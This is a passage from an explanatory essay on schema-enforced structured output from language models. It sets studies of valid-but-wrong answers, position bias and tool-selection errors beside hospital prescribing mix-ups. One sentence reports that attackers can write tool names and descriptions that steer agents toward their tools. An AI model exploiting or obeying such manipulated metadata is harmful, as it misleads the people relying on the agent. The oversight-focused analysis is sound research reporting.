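The theorem also compares blocking with a single free attempt, where any invalid output counts as a failure, so blocking can satisfy the theorem and still be much worse than retrying. If "needed today" is the correct urgency, blocking raises its probability from 36% to 40%, as the theorem requires. But a developer who let the model write freely, and redrew until the output was valid, would get "needed today" 98% of the time, after an average of 2.7 attempts.

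The same division also makes wrong answers more likely, which is the bigger problem for oversight. If "positive" is the right label for the review, blocking "cannot tell" raises the chance of a correct output from 6% to 60%, but it also raises the chance of a valid but wrong output from 4% to 40%. An accuracy score counts both an abstention and a wrong answer as zero, although only the abstention alerts a reviewer.

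In one of the successes that Nguyen and colleagues report, a model had to join the last letters of four names. The model correctly worked out o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". A schema that required exactly four letters corrected this to "oyaa". But the schema would have required a fourth letter even if the model had misread one of the names. The result would then have been a wrong answer that passes the check, instead of a three-letter answer that is obviously wrong.

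### Which errors it rules out, and for which schemas

If the software supports the schema and the model finishes its output, constrained decoding prevents broken syntax, missing required fields, text where a number should be, values outside a closed list and fields the developer never defined. These errors closely resemble the incomplete and unclear orders that nearly disappeared from the Sydney wards.

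Constrained decoding does not guarantee that a model will complete a valid output. Parys and colleagues note that a model can keep opening brackets indefinitely. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes similar endless repetition and reports that it also happens with JSON schemas, more often in smaller models. A length limit eventually cuts off such an output, and the failure is at least easy to see.

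Support for schemas is less complete than the word "guarantee" suggests. OpenAI accepts only part of the JSON Schema language, and limits each schema to 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 closed-list values. It returns an error if a schema is unsupported, which is much safer than silently ignoring a rule.

Geng and colleagues tested six systems on a collection of about 10,000 real schemas, leaving out the easiest and hardest groups. The best system supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial systems, from OpenAI and Google, generally supported the fewest, but they were very reliable on the schemas they accepted. These results are from January 2025, so the exact rankings are probably out of date.

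Geng and colleagues also define a stricter standard, "true coverage", which requires a system to block every invalid output and allow every valid one. A schema can have infinitely many valid outputs, so they could not measure true coverage and instead checked whether the outputs they obtained fitted the schema. A system that wrongly blocks some valid values would pass that check. It could also block the correct answer without producing an error message, which would violate the main condition of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem.

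Checking the output afterwards can cover more schemas than blocking invalid tokens during generation. In *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, a study of 9,558 real schemas, some popular constrained-decoding programs handled only about 50%. Letting the model write freely, then checking and retrying, handled 95% and typically took one to three seconds longer per schema. Part of the gap comes from rules that depend on another part of the output, because the grammars behind most constrained decoding cannot express them.

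*Structured Output*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that some models do not follow a provider's strict setting, which is another reason to check outputs. It also advises developers to test whether a schema improves their results before adopting it, because its effect on performance is unknown in advance.

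## Correct format, wrong answer

Enforcing a schema can eliminate every badly formatted output without making any more of the answers correct. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) examined what happened to the rejected outputs once a schema was enforced. Ray gave three small language models 1,000 problems each, in five families: two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds a key after some swaps, true-or-false logic, and choosing a calendar tool and its settings. The models answered the same problems in several formats, including one in which the prompt asked for JSON and another in which constrained decoding enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

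| Share of outputs | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right and usable | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | 0.0% |

The schema eliminated the invalid outputs, but the share of correct, usable answers fell by one percentage point and the share of valid but wrong answers rose by 39 points. On net, nearly all the outputs that a program would have rejected became wrong answers that it would accept.

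About a fifth of the invalid outputs contained the right answer in broken JSON, which a retry or a program that tolerates such errors might have recovered. If those answers are counted as correct, the models were right 19.7% of the time when the prompt asked for JSON and 11.0% of the time under the schema.

The 88.9% figure partly reflects the choice of problems. The models almost never solved the last-letter and calendar-tool problems in either format, and a schema turns every such failure into a valid but wrong output. On the other three problem families, valid but wrong outputs still rose from about 35% to 82%, while right and usable ones fell from 20% to 18%.

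One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the schema. Its JSON had been so poor that enforcement cut invalid outputs by 53 percentage points, of which about 16 became right answers and 37 became valid but wrong ones. A developer measuring accuracy would have seen an improvement, but a reviewer would have had to catch many more wrong answers without help from the format check.

Forms worked far better in the Sydney hospitals, where they removed about five procedural errors for every technology-related error they introduced. This is likely because a doctor filling in a form usually knows what the patient needs, whereas these models mostly did not have the answer, and requiring them to complete a form could not supply it.

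### The three-hour meeting

Ray also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on a task it clearly could do. The model received 200 requests to schedule a meeting, each stating the date, time, length, attendee and topic, and had to turn each one into a calendar entry. When the prompt only described the format, 91.5% of the entries were correct, but this fell to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Every entry was valid in both cases.

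One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned the right date, time, attendee and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so 180 passed.

The schema brought no benefit here because there were no invalid entries to prevent. A team that monitored only the share of valid outputs would have seen 100% both before and after the change.

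However, all 104 wrong entries had the wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. That looks more like a specific fault in how this model and this decoding software handled one number than a general loss of understanding. The result is good evidence that enforcing a format can cause a large and invisible error, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

Ray tested only models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, on synthetic problems. The largest, Qwen2.5-3B, showed the same pattern as the smaller ones on the five-family problems, with valid but wrong outputs rising from 43.6% to 75.2%. These results don't establish whether the pattern holds in models hundreds of times larger.

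### Valid but wrong outputs from larger models

Somewhat larger models show a smaller shift from invalid outputs to wrong answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested tool calls, which require a model to name the right function and supply the right arguments. Enforcing a schema on Qwen3-8B raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, and the share of correct ones from 52.0% to 57.5%. Of the 15.5% of calls that had been invalid, roughly 5.5 percentage points became correct and 10 became valid but wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%.

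Valid but wrong outputs are common in some settings, even from the best systems. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores whether the values inside the JSON are correct. The best results were 83.0% of values correct for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio, while the share of outputs that passed the JSON check was much higher for all three. The benchmark doesn't show that the format caused these errors, because a model that misinterprets a recording will get the value wrong in prose too.

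Counting such errors is harder in realistic work than in arithmetic. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) reports that automatic scoring flagged problems in schema-valid outputs most often in information extraction and compliance questions, and much less often in summaries. But the scoring can be wrong, and the paper says people must review the flagged outputs before anyone treats the flags as an error rate.

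### Do formats make models less accurate?

Researchers disagree about whether asking for a specific format makes a model worse at the task. Tam, Wu and colleagues started the argument with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and four other models. They compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and other formats, varying the strictness of the format and the wording of the prompts.

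On mathematics and other reasoning tasks, models generally did worse with stricter formats. The most extreme case was a task that required joining the last letters of four names. Llama-3-8B scored about 70% on it in free text and under 10% in JSON mode, which is meant to produce valid JSON without enforcing particular fields. On classification tasks, models did as well in JSON mode as in free text, and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggested that limiting the possible answers had prevented some mistakes in choosing one.

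They also found a simple cause for part of the damage. On the last-letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it answered before reasoning. This defeats the purpose of asking a model to reason step by step.

The best-known reply came from .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free-text and JSON prompts differed. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" but didn't say what the tool was, mention JSON or name any fields. Kurt used a better prompt both with and without software that enforced the format. Llama-3-8B scored 77% on the last-letter task with enforcement and 73% when it wrote JSON unaided.

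Kurt's employer has an interest in the result, and four points on a 150-question test is only six questions. But he is right about the prompts, because a model is unlikely to do well with a format that nobody has described to it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They ran six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt requesting a format, then with the same prompt and constrained decoding. Requesting the format lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6.

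Their explanation is that asking for a format changes how much the model writes. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and right answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most, in either direction.

Lee and colleagues found little or no loss in three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, when they requested a format without enforcing it. On average, all three did slightly better. Enforcing JSON also did little harm, but enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score by 59 points. The model formatted its output perfectly but filled the answer tags with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues think OpenAI had probably trained the model for JSON and the training did not carry over to XML.

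Verma reached the opposite conclusion about the cause, using 200 school mathematics problems and repeating each test five times:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Enforcing JSON rather than only requesting it lowered the three models' scores by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, and Verma attributes the drop to the decoder. The table supports that explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. The other two models still scored higher with enforced JSON than with free answers, so there seems to be no overall loss to explain.

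Nguyen and colleagues proved that blocking tokens cannot by itself make an allowed correct answer less likely, and they tested this on eleven open models. They kept the prompt and the expected format the same and switched only the enforcement on or off. Constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding. They attribute the losses in earlier studies mainly to unequal comparisons between a model reasoning freely and one reasoning inside JSON.

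Much of the gain came from putting information about the answer into the schema. On the last-letter task, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing the JSON format alone did not change the score, but also requiring the answer to have exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argued that the loss in accuracy depends on how close a model is to its limit. Fan asked four closed models for a long, detailed JSON answer to 100 hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o mini from 62.3% to 34.3%. When Fan asked for the same details in prose, Haiku scored 80.7% and GPT-4o mini 53.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the drop.

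Even a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from a mathematics competition. The difference is seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance.

Fan's claim that strong models are unaffected is a weak point in the account. When Fan later reran the most elaborate version of the schema on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% originally. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, because Sonnet's other scores stayed steady. That may be right, but a real format effect would also produce a drop confined to the most demanding format.

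### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring of badly formatted answers. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, GPT-4o was prompted to answer school mathematics problems in JSON and wrapped every answer in a code fence. It scored 0% when the scoring program accepted only bare JSON and 95.7% when the program could extract the answer from the fence.

Nguyen and colleagues count such answers as wrong, so enforcing the format raises the score by removing the fence. In their tests, enforcement raised Gemma2-9B's score on school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%. Only 0.2% of its unconstrained outputs had been readable under their rule. Lee and colleagues instead searched broken outputs for an answer and gave credit for it. Under that rule, a schema can't raise the score by fixing the format, so the results mostly show its drawbacks.

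Accuracy also depends on whether the format leaves room for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17% on Fan's hard problems when the JSON had only an answer field, and 58.7% when it also had a field for reasoning. The main schema in Ray's experiment had only an answer field, which probably explains part of the loss there. In a smaller test on four models, Ray found that 31.5% of answers were right when JSON was requested but not enforced, 26.8% with the answer-only schema, and 36.5% with a schema that also asked for a rationale. The calendar errors need another explanation, since copying "30 minutes" takes no reasoning.

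The size of the output format and the limit on output length explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' study but 36 points in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used simple formats with a reasoning part and an answer part. Fan's full schema took 1,774 characters to describe, and 49% of Haiku's answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought the score back to 84.0%, less than five points below free text. With a light schema, Haiku did slightly better than in free text, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' results.

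Length limits can also produce a false result in the other direction. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text, because its hidden reasoning was switched on and used up the token limit before the model reached an answer. Taken at face value, the number would have made JSON look enormously helpful. (More space is not always the cure, though. GPT-4o mini never ran out of room in Fan's test, and quadrupling its limit moved its score only from 34% to 36%.)

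The remaining disagreement is about particular models and tasks. Several of the studies tested Qwen3-8B, for example. On the competition mathematics that Lee and colleagues used, requesting JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 9.1 points, and enforcing JSON brought the total loss to 15.6. On Verma's school problems, requesting JSON raised the model's score by 4.2 points, and enforcing JSON reduced that gain by 1.2. JSON was more harmful on the harder task, as Fan's theory predicts, although the prompts and scoring also differed. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 25-point loss.

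A measured loss of accuracy can come from the prompt, the decoder or the comparison, depending on the experiment. A current leading model will probably lose little accuracy if it gets a modest JSON schema, a clear description of the schema and space to reason, but a small model with an answer-only form may lose a lot.

Oversight also depends on how visible errors are, and enforcement gives wrong answers a valid format whether or not it makes more answers wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on a harder version of the last-letter task, with eight names. Without enforcement, none of its JSON outputs were readable and it scored 0%. With the JSON format enforced, all of them were readable and it scored 1.8%. Constrained decoding improved accuracy, as the theorem implies it should, but a system that had failed visibly every time now gave wrong answers in a valid format 98% of the time.

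Lee and colleagues found a less extreme effect in the open-weight models they tested. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 55.7%. If right and wrong answers were equally likely to be valid, then valid, correct answers rose from about 32% to 51% of all outputs, and valid but wrong answers rose from about 24% to 41%. This helps a developer who needs usable answers and can check them, but hurts one who was relying on format errors to detect when the model was having difficulty.

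### Reasoning first, formatting second

Most of these researchers recommend fixing this by letting the model work out the answer before it has to put it in the required format. There are several ways to do this.

The easiest fix is to put a reasoning field before the answer field, as in the schemas with a rationale. This helps a lot compared with an answer-only form, but some models reason badly inside JSON. On the four-name task, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned in a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned in ordinary text and then wrote a JSON answer, with the format enforced in both cases. The gap is much smaller among newer models. Nguyen and colleagues measured 88.9% for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning inside the JSON and 92.8% with reasoning in ordinary text, while Qwen3-8B did slightly better with its reasoning inside the JSON.

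A developer can also have the model answer in prose and then use a second call to put the answer into the required format. Tam and colleagues tried this in 2024, and most of their models had nearly the same accuracy as with free text. Lee and colleagues compared it with formatting in a single pass across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Two calls were significantly better in 42 of them and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The drawback is that two calls use about twice as many tokens.

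Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) fit both stages into one call in *Thinking Before Constraining*. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then starts enforcing the schema. In later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to an answer.

Models with a built-in thinking mode, which write out hidden reasoning before the visible answer, separate the two stages without any extra engineering. In Lee and colleagues' tests, switching it on improved formatted answers by an average of 9.2 points. Some of that gain would have come with any format, so it is more informative to compare formatted answers with free answers that also used thinking. Averaged over the four formats, the formatted answers were at most about 3 points behind on any task. Thinking was riskier than two calls, making 11 of the 72 combinations significantly worse, and it did not restore the quality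 that longer writing lost to formatting.

Fan asked models to think and then format their answers within a single reply. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o did better this way than in free text, perhaps because the two-stage instructions themselves helped.

An interface can also rule out the remedy by leaving the model no room to reason. GPT-4o mini scored 10% on the hard problems when Fan forced it to reply with only a tool call, compared with 60% in free text.

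Reasoning first does not help a model that can't solve the problem. It was the best method in Ray's smaller test, where 40.7% of its answers were right. The other 59.3% were wrong, even though every output was valid. A team that used it would get more right answers but would still need something other than a format check to find the wrong ones.

Models sometimes reason correctly and then put the wrong value in the answer field. *When Correct Isn't Usable* tuned its prompts to fix most formatting failures, then used a second model to check the reasoning behind the remaining errors. The second model classified 1.5% to 1.8% of those errors as this kind. A separate formatting call creates another opportunity for the same mistake, and Tam and colleagues found that it slightly reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy.

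Nor can reasoning add an option that the form lacks, such as "cannot tell" for the "Arrived Tuesday" review.

It is unclear whether the remedy would have prevented the three-hour meeting. Ray reports 91.5% accuracy on the calendar test with late formatting, but in that version ordinary code repackaged JSON the model had already written from the prompt alone, so the score had to match the prompt-only score. If the model had instead written "30 minutes" in prose and then filled in the enforced schema itself, it might well have put 180 in the duration field again. When the values are already in a readable form, ordinary code can copy them into the final format and avoid that risk.

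## Wrong choices from lists

A closed list prevents answers that aren't on it, but someone can still choose the wrong item. Hospital researchers call this a selection error. On the Sydney wards, it was the most common way the ordering software contributed to mistakes. Language models also choose wrong items from lists, but for different reasons.

### From a wrong pick to an ordinary order

Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013), in *The safety of electronic prescribing*, describe a doctor who wanted to give a patient methylprednisolone, a steroid, intravenously. The software offered both the sodium succinate, which is the right form for a vein, and the acetate, an oily solution for joints and muscles that should never be injected into a vein. The doctor picked the acetate and clicked past a warning about the two forms. The drug name was spelt correctly and every field was filled in, so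 the finished order looked as deliberate as a correct one.

A doctor who gets a name wrong by hand will often just misspell it. "Methylpredisolone" isn't a drug, so the mistake is visible and prompts a question. A slip on a menu produces the name of a different, real drug, with no trace of the one the doctor had in mind. (Paper isn't immune, since one drug's name in bad handwriting can look like another's.)

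*A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers* (Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox, 2020) reports interviews with 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed at one English hospital. Eighteen of them mentioned choosing the wrong item from a drop-down list. Sometimes the prescriber had clicked on the drug just above or below the right one, and that drug might treat an entirely different condition. The software also suggested a drug after the first few letters were typed, and it was easy to accept the wrong suggestion. One junior doctor contrasted this with handwriting, where "you know what you're writing".

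### How often doctors pick wrongly

Westbrook and colleagues found 493 technology-related errors in 629 admissions to the computerised wards in Sydney, this time including timing errors. Picking the wrong item from a menu caused 214 of them (43%), about one for every three admissions.

At Hospital B, which used MedChart software, most wrong picks were of a drug's strength. One doctor chose 50 mg capsules of cyclosporine for a patient whose dose was 75 mg. The 106 errors like this accounted for nearly all of the hospital's wrong-strength orders after it switched to electronic ordering. At Hospital A, which used Cerner software, the most common wrong pick was of the route of administration.

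| | Hospital B (MedChart) | Hospital A (Cerner) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection errors per 100 admissions | 38.3 | 22.0 |
| All technology-related errors per 100 admissions | 70.5 | 100.6 |
| Selection errors as a share of technology-related errors | 54% | 22% |

MedChart's rate of selection errors per admission was 1.7 times Cerner's. The paper reports the rate as four times as high, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares selection errors with the other technology-related errors at each hospital. Cerner's doctors made more technology-related errors overall, partly because they more often left an unsuitable default time in place.

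The two products differed in how many choices an order required. Cerner encouraged doctors to pick one prewritten order that already contained the drug, strength, dose and form. Most doctors using MedChart entered each part separately, often from its own menu. The comparison suggests that fewer choices per order lead to fewer wrong picks, although the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

The study doesn't show that shorter menus help, although Raban, Merchant and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation*, later summarised it as a finding about fewer menu options. Cerner's menus could be long, and one wrong selection could make the whole order wrong. A doctor who wanted nystatin mouth drops four times a day chose the skin cream at the top of a long menu, then edited the order and ended up prescribing 10 ml of cream every four days.

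Staff had noticed only 66 of the 493 technology-related errors before the study's pharmacists did. Even the pharmacists probably missed some wrong picks. They could recognise one when the drug had nothing to do with the patient's condition and was next to a likely choice on the menu. But Westbrook and colleagues acknowledge that an audit would not have found the error if a doctor had accidentally picked a drug that made sense for the patient.

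Wrong picks also occur in children's prescriptions. In *Medication errors related to computerized order entry for children*, Walsh, Adams and colleagues (2006) reviewed 6,916 orders at a US hospital and found 104 errors. The computer system contributed to 20, and nine of those were wrong picks from drop-down boxes, about one for every 770 orders.

Raban and colleagues followed an Australian children's hospital for four years. Selection errors were less common there than mistakes with new ways of working, such as ordering without looking at the updated medication chart. But selection errors were still happening after four years, and the software did little to prevent them. The hospital has since changed some of its menus.

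### Two letters at a medicine cabinet

The best-known wrong choice from a hospital list happened at a dispensing cabinet, a computerised cupboard from which nurses collect drugs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, describes the case in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*.

In 2017 a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked for something to calm her before a scan. Her doctor ordered Versed, a sedative, and a pharmacist approved the order. A nurse went to the drug cabinet and typed "VE". Nothing came up, because the cabinet searched for generic names by default and the generic name of Versed is midazolam. The nurse then used an override, which gives access to drugs outside the patient's approved list. The nurse typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including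 those used for breathing. The patient died after doctors withdrew life support.

The nurse put the vial in a bag and wrote "PET scan Versed 1-2 mg" on it. The label correctly recorded what the nurse intended, but the vial contained a different drug.

Picking the wrong drug was only one of several failures. The nurse gave it even though vecuronium comes as a powder and Versed as a liquid, and even though the vial carried a warning. Nobody monitored the patient afterwards. But the search made the first mistake easy. A mismatch in names kept the right drug out of the results, and the nurse looked further and accepted a substitute.

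KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* reports seven later mix-ups or near misses in which hospital staff had searched with three letters or fewer. In one, a nurse typed three letters and took ketorolac, a painkiller, instead of ketamine, an anaesthetic; typing a fourth letter would have separated the two drugs.

ISMP recommends requiring at least five letters, and the two main cabinet makers agreed to support this. But the requirement can make drugs harder to find. One nurse told KFF Health News that she spent almost 20 minutes looking for Solu-Medrol, an anti-inflammatory drug, because she had left out the hyphen.

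Five letters aren't always enough, either. In a 2024 study of real drug lists, cited in ISMP's *Call to Action*, the two most similar high-alert drug names on each list most often shared their first six letters. ISMP now wants cabinets to require more letters until only one drug is left. It also wants users to confirm some drugs by selecting the reason the patient needs them, which would help because drugs with similar names often treat different conditions.

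### Why models pick the wrong option

The order of the options and the letters in front of them are part of the text a language model processes, so they can influence its answer even though they have nothing to do with which option is right.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites early tests by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that reordering the options produced accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark. They suspected that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices.

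Newer models are much steadier. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and ran the whole set four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model that ignored position would get the same score each time. The table gives the difference in percentage points between a model's best and worst position:

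| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues found almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V3.2 when its thinking mode was on. A schema with only an answer field requires the model to answer directly, so this is another reason to leave room for reasoning.

Even GPT-5.2, a strong model, had a gap of 20.8 points with reasoning when the questions were in Chinese. A developer who tests a form in English and then uses it in several languages could easily miss this. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the smallest model's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points, perhaps because the right answers in the examples were unevenly spread across the answer letters.

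Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three "decision models", which take a list of choices and return a probability for each without writing any text. He gave each model five identical copies of a correct choice, distinguished only by random labels. An unbiased model would give each copy 20%. Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions picked the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers, depending on the dataset. The third model, Jev, spread its answers more evenly, and on one dataset it favoured the last copy.

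However, when a list contained exactly one correct tool, moving it from first place to tenth changed the accuracy of Jev and Liquid d1 by at most four points. This fits the earlier suspicion that position mainly breaks ties. In a form with clear-cut options, the effect will be small on average but concentrated in the borderline cases. Reviewers would most want to see those cases, but the output doesn't identify them as borderline.

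### When the right option is missing

The nurse at the cabinet took the first result when the right drug didn't appear. Models also often pick a listed option when the right one is missing, even when they are allowed to decline.

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) took 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and deleted the right answer from each. Models could choose one of the remaining options or write "ABSTAIN". In the prompt, Kim and Jung told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and said that they would lose a point for a wrong choice but nothing for abstaining.

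GPT-5 had answered 98.3% of the original questions correctly. When the right answer was removed, it still chose an option 11.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, 52.2% of the time.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. Kim and Jung looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in every run of the original test. When the right answer was missing from the list, GPT-5 still made an invalid choice on these questions 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time.

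On the questions it could reliably solve, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% when the prompt also said there might be no valid option. Changing the size of the penalty had little effect. A developer who adds an escape value should therefore also explain in the prompt when to use it.

Models may make fewer invalid choices in mathematics because they can check whether their result is on the list. On 340 questions from a mixture of subjects, GPT-5-mini made an invalid choice 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The comparison is rough because the two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of options.

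The "Arrived Tuesday" review was an easy case for an escape value, because the model already favoured "cannot tell". If a model puts most of its probability on a wrong option, adding "cannot tell" won't help much.

An escape value can also lead a model to miss a right answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), 28 models scored an average of 0.738 on ordinary questions, 0.674 when "none of the above" was a wrong option, and 0.350 when it was the right answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do better, but the small loss when the option is wrong is worth measuring before a developer adds it to every field.

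A model's confidence also does not reliably show that the right option is missing. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos and found that they were nearly as confident in their chosen option when the right one was missing. In Munot's tests, Jev and Liquid d1 chose an option from every list that had no correct choice, with an average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. A rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would miss many of these wrong choices.

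### Long lists of tools and codes

An AI agent often must choose a tool from a list of dozens or hundreds. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) describes the danger of tools that are plausible but wrong for the current step, such as one that will only be useful later. A call to the wrong tool can still be valid, and it may take effect before anyone checks it.

Models seem to make more wrong choices when lists are long. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points when a model saw 100 candidates instead of 10, although the longer list almost always included what it needed. The paper also cites Anthropic's experience that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool or the wrong settings, especially when tools have similar names.

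A tool's description also affects whether the model chooses it. According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), earlier researchers found that editing a description could increase a tool's use more than tenfold, and attackers can exploit this by writing names and descriptions that make the model more likely to choose their tools. Hospital menus have no close equivalent because drug companies don't write the entries.

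Medical coding is an extreme example of choosing from a long list. A coder reads a doctor's notes and assigns standard codes for billing and records. The American system has about 72,000 billable codes arranged in a tree, so every code has closely related ones. I11.0 means hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, and I11.9 means the same disease without it. Both codes are valid, but swapping them changes whether the record shows heart failure.

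Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, had experts code 207 outpatient notes and tested language models on 120 of them. They measured performance by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right codes and adds few wrong ones. The best model with a simple prompt, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43.0 out of 100. Its score rose to 53.8 when they also accepted codes from the same branch, up to two levels above the exact code.

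Near misses account for a substantial part of the errors, but a larger part remains even under the generous scoring. *LearnActCoder* (2026), which sorted 1,028 coding mismatches, likewise found extra codes and missing codes alongside codes of the wrong type or level of detail. Better lists won't fix cases where the model failed to assign a code. The models Yuan and colleagues tested are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current systems code.

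### Which fixes help

The most obvious fix is to shorten the list. For tools, a program can search the full catalogue and show the model only the few that best match the request. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 121 tools and reports that when the search returned a single tool, it was the right one 92.1% of the time. This figure measures the accuracy of the search, so it doesn't show that shorter lists improve the model's choices, although the paper takes it as evidence that they do. In the other 7.9% of cases, the model would not see the right tool, so a shortlist needs an escape value of its own, such as a request to search again.

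The evidence on list length is also hard to interpret. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that accuracy dropped sharply as the number of available tools grew, but the tasks with more tools were also harder and often needed several tools together. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that growing a library from 100 to 500 tools sometimes lowered accuracy, and attributed this to near-duplicates that crowded out the right tool during the search. If that is right, removing near-duplicates may matter more than reducing the total number of tools.

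Distinct names may also help a model choose correctly from a list. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites studies in which accuracy fell as researchers added tools with similar meanings. Because those studies made lists more confusing, they don't show that renaming existing tools would raise accuracy by the same amount. Still, renaming takes little work and makes the output easier for a reviewer to read.

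One way to reduce a model's preference for certain positions in a list is to shuffle the options during training. *Maya a1* (2026) reports a test of this on a small model built to choose from lists, using 270 questions with 12 options, each in 24 random orders. Without shuffled training, the model's accuracy varied by 4.5 points with the position of the right answer. With it, the variation fell to 1.4 points, which could be chance. But the order still changed the model's answer on 10.7% of the questions, only slightly less than the 13.0% without shuffled training.

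A developer can also shuffle the options. A single shuffle only spreads the errors across the options. Asking the same question in several orders is more useful, because disagreement between the answers exposes some subtle errors and is a reason to send the case to a person. This takes several calls instead of one, and it can't catch a model that picks the same wrong option every time. *Bits or permutations?* describes PriDe, a method that needs fewer calls. It shuffles the options for a small sample of questions to estimate the model's preference for each letter, then corrects later answers for that preference.

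The last fix is to let the model answer in its own words and then match the answer to the list. *Bits or permutations?* cites evidence that written answers change less when the options are reordered than the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D. But matching introduces its own errors. *H-DDx* (2025) tested it on 101 diagnoses that clinicians had matched to codes by hand. A search for the closest code was right 71.3% of the time, and adding a language model to choose among the search results raised this to 93.1%. Most of the remaining errors were closely related diagnoses, such as alcoholic hepatitis in place of alcoholic steatohepatitis.

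Yuan and colleagues instead had the model propose a code first. A program then looked up that code's neighbours in the official tree and index, and the model chose among them with access to the patient's notes. This raised the F1 score by up to 16 points. Adding more distantly related codes made the candidates more likely to include the right one, but also made the choice harder.

In another of their examples, the model wrote the correct description of a disease next to the wrong code. If the form had asked only for the code, nobody could have seen the contradiction. With both fields, a program can look up the code's official name and compare it with what the model wrote. Similarly, ISMP's proposed question about the reason for a drug might have stopped a nurse who wanted a sedative from taking a paralysing agent.

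## Defaults, required fields and invented values

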